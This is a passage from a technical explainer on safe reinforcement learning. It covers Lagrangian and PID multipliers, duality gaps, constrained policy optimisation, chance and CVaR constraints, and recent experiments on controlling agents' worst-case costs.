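L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

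where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ is zero or more. When reward and cost have the same discount factor, as Wachi and colleagues point out, their values simply add. Maximising L for a fixed λ is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Training alternates between two steps:

1. **Policy step.** Improve the policy for the reward r − λc.
2. **Multiplier step.** Estimate the mean cost of the new policy and set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

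The penalty weight λ increases when the policy's expected total cost is above the limit and decreases when it is below. Training the policy to convergence before each change to λ would be very slow, so most implementations alternate a small policy update with an even smaller change to λ.

The robot shows how this can go wrong. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.6. The robot always takes the shortcut, so its mean cost is 1.5 and λ rises by 0.3 at each update. With the penalty included, the shortcut is worth 1 − λ more than the detour, so the robot keeps taking it until λ reaches 1.2. It then switches to the detour, its mean cost drops to 0.5, and λ falls to 0.9, which makes the shortcut worthwhile again. From then on λ alternates between 0.9 and 1.2. Over this cycle the mean cost is 1 and the mean reward is 0.5, the best possible. But neither policy is satisfactory on its own, because always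 taking the shortcut breaks the limit and always taking the detour earns nothing.

Larger problems add a delay, because the policy takes time to respond to a new penalty. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the resulting oscillation and overshoot in terms of control theory. The usual multiplier step adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. A sum of past errors can stay large after the error itself has gone, so the penalty keeps pushing for too long. They add two terms, giving roughly

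λ = K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (change in e)

where e is the current mean cost minus the budget, the three constants are settings, and λ may not go below zero. The first term reacts to the violation at once, and the last reacts when cost is rising, before it has gone far over the limit. Stooke and colleagues report that this damped the oscillations and gave the best results up to then on the Safety Gym benchmark.

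The improvement may depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and a standard Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. In its car-driving task, mean cost during training was 13.7 with the extra terms and 16.7 without them. Under both methods, the costliest 1% of runs cost at least 64. On another task, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

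Starting with a large λ doesn't solve the problem either. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial multiplier of 1,000 in two simple environments, and the agent stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. They also argue that the penalty can fall while the agent is harmless and then be too low when the agent learns something new. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could.

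### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

There may be no fixed multiplier that corresponds to the constrained problem. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, because for a feasible policy the penalty term is zero or adds to the total. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest D(λ) and the best feasible reward. If the gap is positive, even the best multiplier gives an overestimate of that reward.

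Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that there is no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. The proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policy for a tight budget and the best policy for a loose one. This average is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose mean reward and mean cost are the averages of those of the first two. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which rules out a gap. Altman had earlier found, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, no gap between two linear programmes for problems with a total-cost limit.

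In the robot example, L = x(1 − λ) + λ/2, where x is the probability of taking the shortcut. The maximum of L over x is D, which equals 1 − λ/2 when λ is below 1 and λ/2 when λ is 1 or more. D is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals ½, the best feasible reward.

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can approximate every policy to within ε, the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved the policy step exactly, and grew when they forced the policy to treat neighbouring squares alike. They concede that many networks in use are less flexible than the theorem requires, because they output only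 the mean and perhaps the variance of an action.

A zero duality gap also depends on knowing which environment the agent is in. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that must satisfy the limit under the worst of several possible transition models. It gives an example with a nonzero gap that disappears when only one model is possible. This is probably because the worst model for reward may differ from the worst for cost, so a single occupancy measure no longer determines both.

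Even without a gap, the multiplier may not lead to a good policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that monitors two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two moves with equal probability is optimal, since the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

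Now suppose that time at the base earns a reward of 1 and time at the two sites earns λ₁ and λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time, but the reward doesn't make it divide the rest evenly between the sites. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot stays at that site forever. If both weights equal 1, all three places earn the same reward, so every policy is optimal. The right policy is among them, but the weighted reward doesn't favour it over the others.

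The two results are compatible because the first is about the *value* of the best policy, while the second is about finding that policy. With the best multipliers, every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian, but many other policies may maximise it too. In the robot example with a budget of 1, λ = 1 gives the correct value of ½, but the shortcut and the detour then have the same Lagrangian value.

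Such ties are common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so whenever the constrained problem can be solved only by acting at random, the random policy ties with some deterministic one at the best multiplier. The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even, but if the opponent can adapt, the only safe strategy is to play all three equally often too. If the Lagrangian has a single best policy, the usual method approaches the solution.

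Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose training one policy that takes the multipliers λ as an extra input, then continuing to update λ after training, while the robot works. If the robot has spent too little time at a site, the weight of that site rises until the robot goes there, so λ tracks how far behind the robot is. Under their assumptions, the long-run averages of a run meet the requirements with probability one, and the reward is within ηB²/2 of the best, where B bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its target. In a simulation with four sites, all 100 runs met their targets over 200,000 steps. Because the guarantee is about long-run averages, it is of little use for short runs, such as those of two steps.

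One can also average the policies from all rounds of training, for example by drawing one of them at random. With neural networks, this requires storing many networks, because averaging their weights does not average their behaviour.

Continuing to run an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm after training would have a similar effect in theory, but the policy has to relearn its behaviour after each switch. In one experiment, the multiplier λ₁ passed 1 at about iteration 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. During the delay, λ₁ kept rising and the shortfall grew.

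### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training, instead of waiting for a multiplier to converge. At each update, the algorithm predicts how a new policy would change the mean cost and rejects changes that would push it over the limit.

The prediction uses the *cost advantage* A_C(s, a). This is the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the expected future cost of following the current policy from the start. If πₖ is the current policy and π a new one, then

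J_C(π) − J_C(πₖ) = E[A_C(s, a)] ÷ (1 − γ)

is exact when the states come from running the *new* policy. Nobody has run that policy yet, so CPO takes the states from the current one. This approximation is its *surrogate* for the true cost.

The surrogate is accurate only if the two policies visit similar states. CPO therefore searches within a *trust region*, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most δ on average. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The full update is

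maximise E[A(s, a)], where A is the same advantage for reward

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] ÷ (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average divergence from πₖ ≤ δ

Because the surrogate is an approximation, the new policy can still exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Smaller steps and shorter horizons make the bound tighter. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.07. The theory does show which way the error goes as δ shrinks, but the evidence that CPO works has to come from experiments.

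Solving this update exactly is too slow for a large network, so the implementation further approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy, and the divergence as quadratic. The resulting problem is small, and the algorithm computes its multipliers from scratch at each update, whereas the Lagrangian method carries old ones forward. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the limits. If the current policy exceeds a cost limit by so much that no step within the trust region would fix it, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. In most of the experiments, the cost also included a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, as a further margin.

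In tests with a moving point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO kept the cost near the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often went above or below it. Later results are less favourable to CPO. In the car-driving task of *Saute RL*, its mean cost during training was 16.8, about the same as the standard Lagrangian method's and not far below the 19.9 of an agent trained with no constraint.

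### Satisfying the limit during training

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) count CPO among the algorithms that ensure safety only once training has converged. They set the harder requirement that expected cost stay within the budget in every training episode, even though the agent doesn't yet know how its actions affect the world.

The method learns a model of the environment and its uncertainty, then samples several complete models that fit the data so far. A policy is acceptable only if its expected cost stays below a slightly reduced budget in every sampled model. With enough samples, there is a high probability that at least one is close to the true environment, in which case an acceptable policy also stays within the original budget there. As data accumulate, the samples become more alike and the test excludes fewer policies.

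An agent that visits only familiar states would learn nothing new. Earlier methods either give it a bonus for exploring, which designers have to tune, or let it explore first and pursue reward later. Vignola and colleagues place ActSafe, a 2025 method, in the second group and note that such methods may sacrifice reward early in training. Their own method instead requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of information, so the agent explores only when the most rewarding policy would gather too little.

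The guarantee requires the designer to have a rough model of the environment with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every environment the model allows. Vignola and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since without it no first action can be certified as safe. The proof can also require a very large number of samples, though they found that far fewer were enough in practice. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot. For the larger simulated tasks, they used a set of neural networks without the full guarantee. The proof covers the *expected* cost of each training policy, so a single training run can still go over budget.

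*SafeMPO*, presented at a 2026 conference, moves agents that are already over the limit towards the feasible set more gradually, because forcing a policy there in one step can make training unstable. The method first computes improved action probabilities, without restricting them to what a network can represent, and guarantees that they move towards the feasible set. It then trains the network to match them. This gives steady progress towards the limit, which is a weaker guarantee than never exceeding it.

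### Judging whole runs instead of single states

Lagrangian methods and CPO both turn a limit on the total cost of a run into judgements about single states and actions. This would lose nothing with respect to the mean if the algorithm knew the expected future cost of each state exactly, but it has to estimate these costs from a limited number of runs. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) argue in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* that errors in these estimates are a main weakness of such methods. If the estimates are too high, the agent becomes overcautious, and if they are too low, it exceeds the limit.

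Even exact estimates would not keep each run within budget. At the robot's junction, the shortcut has an expected future cost of 1 whether or not the budget is already spent.

Hoang and colleagues keep the budget as a limit on the total cost of a run. Their algorithm uses the current policy to generate a batch of runs, then labels each run good if its reward reaches a threshold and its total cost is within budget, and bad otherwise. A classifier learns which state-action pairs are typical of bad runs, as opposed to good runs and the policy's own behaviour. The policy update moves the agent away from those pairs, and the cycle repeats with new runs. The algorithm never estimates future cost.

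The supporting theory starts from the observation that a policy's mean cost would be within budget if it gave every over-budget run a probability of zero and scaled up the other probabilities in proportion. If the removed runs also had no more than average reward, the mean reward would not fall. In an example with four routes, removing the one with high cost and low reward raises the mean reward from 3.5 to 3.6 and lowers the mean cost.

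That example is unusually favourable because its environment has no randomness. The robot with a budget of 1 can't make runs over the dry patch more likely, because the patch is determined by chance. The practical algorithm is also limited because the labels apply to whole runs, while the classifier scores single pairs of state and action. Taking the shortcut at the junction occurs in a good run after the dry patch and in a bad run after the wet one. The method therefore avoids errors in estimating cost, but it can't distinguish these two cases if the state doesn't record which patch the robot crossed.

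Hoang and colleagues tested it against the methods it was meant to replace on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 18. On all six, it earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit, ahead of CPO and of a Lagrangian method that came second overall. It had an advantage because it started from a policy that the Lagrangian method had already trained under a looser limit of 28. It still outperformed that method when the starting policy had received less training.

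Both kinds of label were needed, as versions that used only good or only bad runs did worse. Copying the actions in good runs earned the most reward in two tasks but broke the cost limit. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the limit is so strict that the starting policy hardly ever produces a good run. The method is also stricter than the expected-cost constraint requires, because it labels a run as bad even when lower-cost runs would keep the average within the limit.

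### Learning from recorded runs with a target cost

*Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded runs and no new interaction, so the agent can't cause harm during training. Some offline methods adapt the tools described above. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions, in its review of the field, versions that use Lagrange multipliers and one called COptiDICE that uses occupancy measures. COptiDICE estimates how to reweight the recorded behaviour to maximise reward while keeping expected cost below a bound. Most of these methods are trained for one budget and need retraining for another.

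A *constrained decision transformer* avoids this by treating the budget as an input. It is a sequence model, of the same general type as a language model, that predicts actions instead of words. For each step of a recorded run, the designer computes two numbers: the reward still to come in that run, or *return-to-go*, and the cost still to come, or *cost-to-go*. The model learns to predict the recorded action from the current state, these two numbers and a stretch of recent history. Its training loss is

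−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, return-to-go, cost-to-go, recent history)

summed over all steps of all runs. To use the model, an operator enters a desired total reward and a desired total cost. After each step, the program subtracts what the agent has just earned and spent, and the model predicts the next action from the new targets. A different budget requires only a different starting number.

The running target gives the agent information that a policy based only on the ordinary state lacks. With a target cost of 1, the robot would reach the junction with a cost-to-go of 0 after the wet patch and 1 after the dry patch, so it could learn to take the shortcut only after the dry patch.

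But the model learns to *match* a target cost, whereas a budget is only an upper limit. Its training also treats reward and cost alike, although the designer wants as much reward as possible and merely enough thrift to stay within budget. Bai and colleagues show what an ideal model would learn from unlimited data:

π(a | s, target) = β(a | s) · P(target | s, a) ÷ P(target | s)

where β is the policy that produced the recordings. The model takes the recorded actions and favours those that tended to lead to the target. If an operator asks for high reward at low cost and few recorded runs achieved both, the model has little to go on.

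Their error bound depends on α, a lower bound on the probability that a recorded run has exactly the requested reward and cost. The gap between the request and the average result is at most proportional to (1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps in a run. Halving α nearly doubles the bound when α is small, and doubling H quadruples it.

Bai and colleagues respond by adding a Lagrangian penalty to the sequence model, whose weight rises and falls with the estimated cost. They also give more weight to recorded runs with a good balance of reward and cost, and use a learned estimate of future reward to keep the model from becoming overcautious. On a standard set of offline tasks, the model achieved better combinations of reward and cost than earlier methods over several budgets, without retraining. The penalty pushes the model toward lower cost, which matching alone does not do, but the result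 still depends on which runs were recorded.

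## Limits on the tail and on the chance of violation

A limit on mean cost does not limit how much the cost varies from run to run. Suppose a policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of trained agents' worst runs. A designer can limit how often such high-cost runs happen or how bad they are.

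### Chance constraints and CVaR

Write C for the total cost of a run. A chance constraint limits the share of runs that go over budget:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

A chance constraint does not limit how far the cost exceeds the threshold. The policy above meets a chance constraint with δ = 10%, and would still meet it if each of its ten bad runs had a cost of one million.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst given fraction of runs. For a fraction α,

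CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where q(u) is the u-quantile, the lowest cost that at least a share u of runs does not exceed. With 100 runs and α = 0.1, CVaR is simply the mean of the ten highest totals. In the example it is 100, so a CVaR limit of 25 rules the policy out. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) is one of many recent papers that put the limit on CVaR instead of the mean.

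A policy whose CVaR is within budget also meets the chance constraint with δ = α, because if more than a share α of runs went over budget, the average cost of the worst α would be over budget too. The reverse doesn't hold, as the robot with a budget of 1 shows. If a quarter of its runs may go over budget, its best policy earns a reward of 0.75. But the worst quarter of runs under that policy cost 2 each, so the policy violates a CVaR limit of 1 on that quarter. Any CVaR limit of 1 with α up to one half rules out runs that cost 2. Half of all runs cross the wet patch and cost at least 1, so the worst α of runs include none that cost less than 1 to offset those that cost 2. The best reward is therefore 0.5, as under an every-run budget.

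Since costs can't be negative, a limit on the mean cost also bounds CVaR, though weakly. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs is at most ten times the overall mean.

### The probability of ever being unsafe

A *joint* chance constraint applies to a set U of unsafe states and to all the steps of a run together:

P(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ δ

Limiting the probability of a violation at each step is much weaker than limiting it over the whole run. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, 63% of 100-step runs contain a violation. However, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that tasks without an end usually need the per-step limit, because under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

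The joint probability isn't a sum of charges for separate steps, so the standard tools for expected cost don't apply to it directly. A common solution is to replace it with a sum that is never smaller. Let Aₜ be the event that the agent is unsafe at step t, in a run with steps 0 to H. Then

P(A₀ or A₁ or … or A_H) ≤ P(A₀) + P(A₁) + … + P(A_H)

This is the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality. It holds because the left side counts each violating run once, while the right side counts it once for every unsafe step. Each probability on the right is also the mean of an indicator that equals 1 when the agent is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and a sum of means is the mean of the sum. The right side is therefore

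E[number of unsafe steps]

which is an ordinary expected cost. Wachi and colleagues give this proof, following earlier work on space exploration robots.

The bound can be very loose. If 1 run in 100 enters the unsafe zone and stays there for 100 steps, the probability of a violation is 0.01 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1. The expected number is the probability of a violation times the average number of unsafe steps in a violating run, so the bound is exact if every violating run has one unsafe step, for example because the run ends there. If each violating run has 100 unsafe steps, a limit of 0.01 on the expected number allows only 1 run in 10,000 to enter the zone.

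Schmid and colleagues measured the effect of this looseness. They solved the joint problem exactly by adding a yes-or-no flag to the state that records whether the run has been safe so far, and compared the result with the union bound. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to steer under random disturbances, and the lowest-cost positions were inside the unsafe zone. When the vehicle had to stay safe with probability 0.6, the exact method found a policy with a cost of 4,122, against 5,822 with the bound. At a required probability of 0.1, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. Part of this second gap arose because the bound underestimated how safe the policies were. Choosing policies with the bound but calculating their true safety reduced the cost to 3,330.

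The bound also changes how an agent fails. In another test, a fishery had to keep its stock above a minimum for 100 steps with probability 0.75. A stock that fell below the minimum almost never recovered, so an earlier collapse led to more unsafe steps. No policy met the requirement when safety was measured with the union bound. When Schmid and colleagues kept the penalty for each unsafe step but measured safety correctly, the resulting policy fished cautiously for most of the period and then drove the stock below the minimum near the end. It caught 121.69 units, compared with 130.13 for the exact method at the same level of safety.

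For the same reason, the less safe of two policies can do better under the bound. Schmid and colleagues describe one policy that has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and staying unsafe, and another that has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. Their expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second policy does better under the bound even though it is twice as likely to become unsafe.

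Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise between counting unsafe steps and judging whole runs. A learning algorithm can estimate the gradient of the joint probability without bias, but the estimate is noisy because it depends on everything that happens in a run. Counting unsafe steps gives less noisy estimates but solves a different problem. Chen and Paternain count windows of N + 1 consecutive steps that contain any unsafe step, and limit the expected number to δ. With N = 0 the constraint is the union bound, and when one window covers the whole run it is the joint chance constraint. They prove that every window length in between also guarantees the required probability of safety.

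A medium-length window can, however, penalise a brief violation more than either extreme does, because a single unsafe step in the middle of a long run falls into N + 1 windows. Their algorithm partly avoids this problem. It uses windows to decide when the agent earns a safety bonus, but adjusts the size of the bonus according to whether complete runs are safe. On six simulated driving and rolling tasks, they report a better balance of return and safety with medium-length windows than with either extreme.

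### When an allowance for failure becomes an incentive

A chance constraint permits some failures, and an optimiser will use that allowance if failing improves the objective. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* demonstrates this with a delivery robot that has to reach its target safely in at least 60% of runs while using little energy. The standard optimal policy abandons the delivery in some runs to save energy and takes a long, safe route in the others. This makes sense if a violation is reversible, such as an office getting a few degrees too warm, but it makes little sense for an airline, because saving fuel on some flights doesn't make up for a crash.

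The paper's remedy is to minimise only the cost of safe runs. In 1,000 simulations, successful deliveries then used 19.7 units of energy on average, compared with 21.8 under the standard policy. In a smaller example, one action costs nothing and always fails, while another costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If 25% of runs must be safe, the standard optimum is to choose each action half the time. Once the cost of failed runs no longer counts, always choosing the second action is as good as this mixture, and it makes 50% of runs safe. The new objective removes the incentive to fail deliberately, but the designer must still choose an acceptable failure rate.

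### Training against the tail

The most direct way to train for a chance constraint on total cost is to define a separate cost that is 1 at the end of each over-budget run and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the probability of going over budget, so Lagrangian methods and CPO can limit it like any other expected cost. Learning from this cost is difficult because it is rarely nonzero. With a 2% violation rate, a batch of 100 runs contains about two that go over budget.

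CVaR responds to the size of bad outcomes as well as their number. It also has a second form that is easier to optimise:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α

For a fixed threshold η, the right side is an ordinary mean, which an algorithm can estimate from sampled runs. The algorithm can then alternate between adjusting η and improving the policy. Only runs above η contribute to the penalty, so the algorithm still learns from just a small part of its data.

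*BCPPO* (2026), which proposes a tail-aware method of its own, distinguishes this use of sampled tails from methods that learn a distribution of costs. The second group uses a *distributional cost critic*. An ordinary cost critic predicts the expected future cost of an action in a given state, whereas a distributional one predicts a set of quantiles. To learn the 0.9 quantile, for example, the training loss counts underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, which pushes the prediction towards a value that 90% of outcomes stay below. The average of the highest predicted quantiles is an estimate of CVaR, and the policy maximises

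predicted reward − λ × predicted CVaR of cost

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write that Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an influential algorithm for limiting tail costs, takes this approach. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses several critics and discards their lowest cost predictions and highest reward predictions, so that the policy relies less on optimistic errors.

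The tail of future cost from one state can differ from the tail of the whole run's cost. At the robot's junction, every quantile of the shortcut's future cost is 1 after either patch, so even a perfect distributional critic can't tell the two cases apart unless the state includes the cost so far. Tetteh and Fleming also point out that critics usually predict discounted costs, while a run's budget applies to the undiscounted total.

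### A bound from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the tail directly. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability that a quantity is far above its mean. If total cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and μ is below the budget d, then

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

The right side is no more than δ exactly when

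μ + σ √(1/δ − 1) ≤ d

Any policy that meets this condition also meets the chance constraint, whatever its cost distribution. For δ = 10% the square root is 3, and for δ = 2% it is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. In the example with ten bad runs, the standard deviation is 30 and the left side is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, the same as the CVaR of the worst tenth. For most distributions, the Cantelli condition is stricter than the CVaR limit, which is stricter than the chance constraint.

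The algorithm needs the mean of C² to compute the variance, and C² isn't a sum of fixed step costs. Tangri and Calliess split it into steps by giving each step the cost cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ, where yₜ is the cost so far. A robot that crosses the wet patch and takes the shortcut gets step costs of 1 and then 1 + 2, which add up to 2² = 4. The agent's state therefore has to include yₜ. The policy update then follows CPO, with one limit on the mean and another on the Cantelli condition. If no policy in the trust region satisfies both, the algorithm ignores reward for that update. It reduces the mean if the mean is too high, and otherwise reduces the Cantelli violation.

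Every run with a nonzero cost helps to estimate the mean and variance used in this bound. As the permitted violation rate shrinks, estimates based on over-budget runs or on the worst few runs become noisier relative to what they measure, while Canary's estimates stay stable. This advantage holds only if the share of runs with any cost is larger than the permitted violation rate.

Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times in three simulated environments, allowing up to 2% of runs to exceed a cost limit. In EcoAnt, the agent is a four-legged robot with a limited battery. In PointGoal, it drives to targets past hazards, and in IcyLake, it moves on a small grid with icy squares. The table gives averages over the second half of training.

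| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69.4% over, reward 1,321 | 51.2% over, reward 69.0 | 30.8% over, reward 1.00 |
| CPO with a charge of 1 per over-budget run | 3.0% over, reward 203 | 6.0% over, reward 12.1 | 4.1% over, reward 0.96 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8% over, reward 123 | 1.5% over, reward 6.4 | 2.0% over, reward 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% over, reward 81 | 1.1% over, reward 4.0 | 1.6% over, reward 0.67 |

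Canary had the lowest violation rate in every environment, and 82 of its 90 training runs stayed within the 2% target. It also earned the least reward of the methods in the table. In PointGoal, the CVaR version of CPO met the target just as often, in 87% of training runs, and earned more reward. No Canary run in EcoAnt or PointGoal satisfied the Cantelli condition. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, instead of the required 7. Canary met the 2% target in most of those runs only because the inequality is conservative.

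A less conservative option is to assume that costs follow a normal distribution, as the original version of WCSAC does. The mean cost then has to be only about two standard deviations below the budget for a 2% violation rate. But at the means and variances that Canary reached in EcoAnt, a normal distribution predicts a violation rate of about one in a billion, and the actual rate was two million times higher.

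### Tetteh and Fleming's tests

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether standard algorithms, which limit only the mean, also control the worst episodes. They used navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments in which an agent must reach targets or press buttons while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a budget of 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and called it tail-safe if the ten worst episodes stayed within the budget on average.

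The five algorithms were CPO, another constrained method called FOCOPS, and Lagrangian versions of the standard algorithms SAC, TRPO and PPO.

| Task | Algorithm | Worst-decile cost | Mean cost | Return | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 (4.4 × budget) | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 (4.6 × budget) | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 (5.4 × budget) | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
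| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 (5.6 × budget) | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 (9.2 × budget) | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 (9.8 × budget) | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 (14.1 × budget) | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 (14.0 × budget) | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 (18.2 × budget) | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |

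None of the nine rows was tail-safe, since the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO fits the paper's title, because its mean cost of 19 was within the budget while its tail cost was 139, but it had almost stopped doing the task. In the other eight rows the mean cost exceeded the budget too, so those algorithms failed to meet the constraint they were built for. Each row is based on only one to four trained policies.

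The researchers then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on PointGoal1:

- *Feasibility gating* learns to predict whether the agent can stay safe from a given state. The agent pursues reward where it can, and elsewhere only tries to reduce the predicted violation. They tried 13 versions.
- *Budget as state* tells the agent what share of its budget is left, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. They tried four settings.
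- A *tail-driven Lagrangian* sets the penalty weight from the costs of the last ten training episodes, using either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. With ten episodes, the CVaR of the worst tenth is just the cost of the single worst episode, which makes it a noisy signal. They tried eight versions.
- A *quantile critic* predicts 32 quantiles of future cost and penalises actions with a high upper tail. They tried four versions.

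All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the worst-decile cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Nine more training runs, using the last two methods on PointButton1, produced returns near zero and tail costs of 200 to 420. Each of the 38 configurations had one training run, and only 17 of the PointGoal1 results, including one for an agent with no constraint, came from the full evaluation after training.

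The results were much better in four *locomotion* tasks, where a simulated body must move forward and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's controller, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with exploration that favours uncertain but promising actions. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, it earned a return of 2,868 with a worst-decile cost of zero. It was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five on Walker2d, where the tail cost was 28.3 in the fifth run.

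These successes did not depend on a tail-aware method. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the *mean* predicted cost was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. So was SAC-Lagrangian when its training budget was lowered to 10 or 5, although each setting had only one training run. But on four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the two Lagrangian baselines were tail-safe, and no mean return was higher than 8. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a tail of 204. Apart from rounding, the tail can be at most ten times the mean, so practically all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes, as in the invented example.

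Tetteh and Fleming propose that an agent can control its tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In evaluations of 200 episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the agent has to go, so a penalty strong enough to keep the agent away from them also keeps it from its goal.

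They call this an association because at least one method controlled the tail on each locomotion task, none did on any navigation task, and the two groups of tasks differ in many other ways. Frequent safe episodes aren't sufficient to control the tail either. In a test with two hazards on PointGoal1, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst tenth still had an average cost of 116.

### Constraint, optimiser or task?

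The choice of constraint can't explain most of these failures. Limiting the mean doesn't constrain the tail, but most of the standard algorithms violated that limit too, and constraints on the tail did no better. On several locomotion tasks, penalising the mean was enough.

Some of the harder navigation tasks may have no policy that is both safe and rewarding, but this doesn't explain why policies with almost no return on PointGoal1 still had such high tail costs. The hazards there don't move, so an agent that starts outside them can avoid all cost by standing still, yet the training methods didn't find even this policy.

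Tetteh and Fleming's test with different numbers of hazards also suggests that training affected the results. OQ-SAC earned a return of about 27 with one, four or eight hazards, but −0.4 with two. Two hazards can hardly make the task impossible if the agent can do it with eight, so that training run probably went badly. The tail grew from 41 with one hazard to 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen, which suggests that crowded layouts are harder. But the penalty weight was the same throughout, so the test doesn't show how small the tail could have been.

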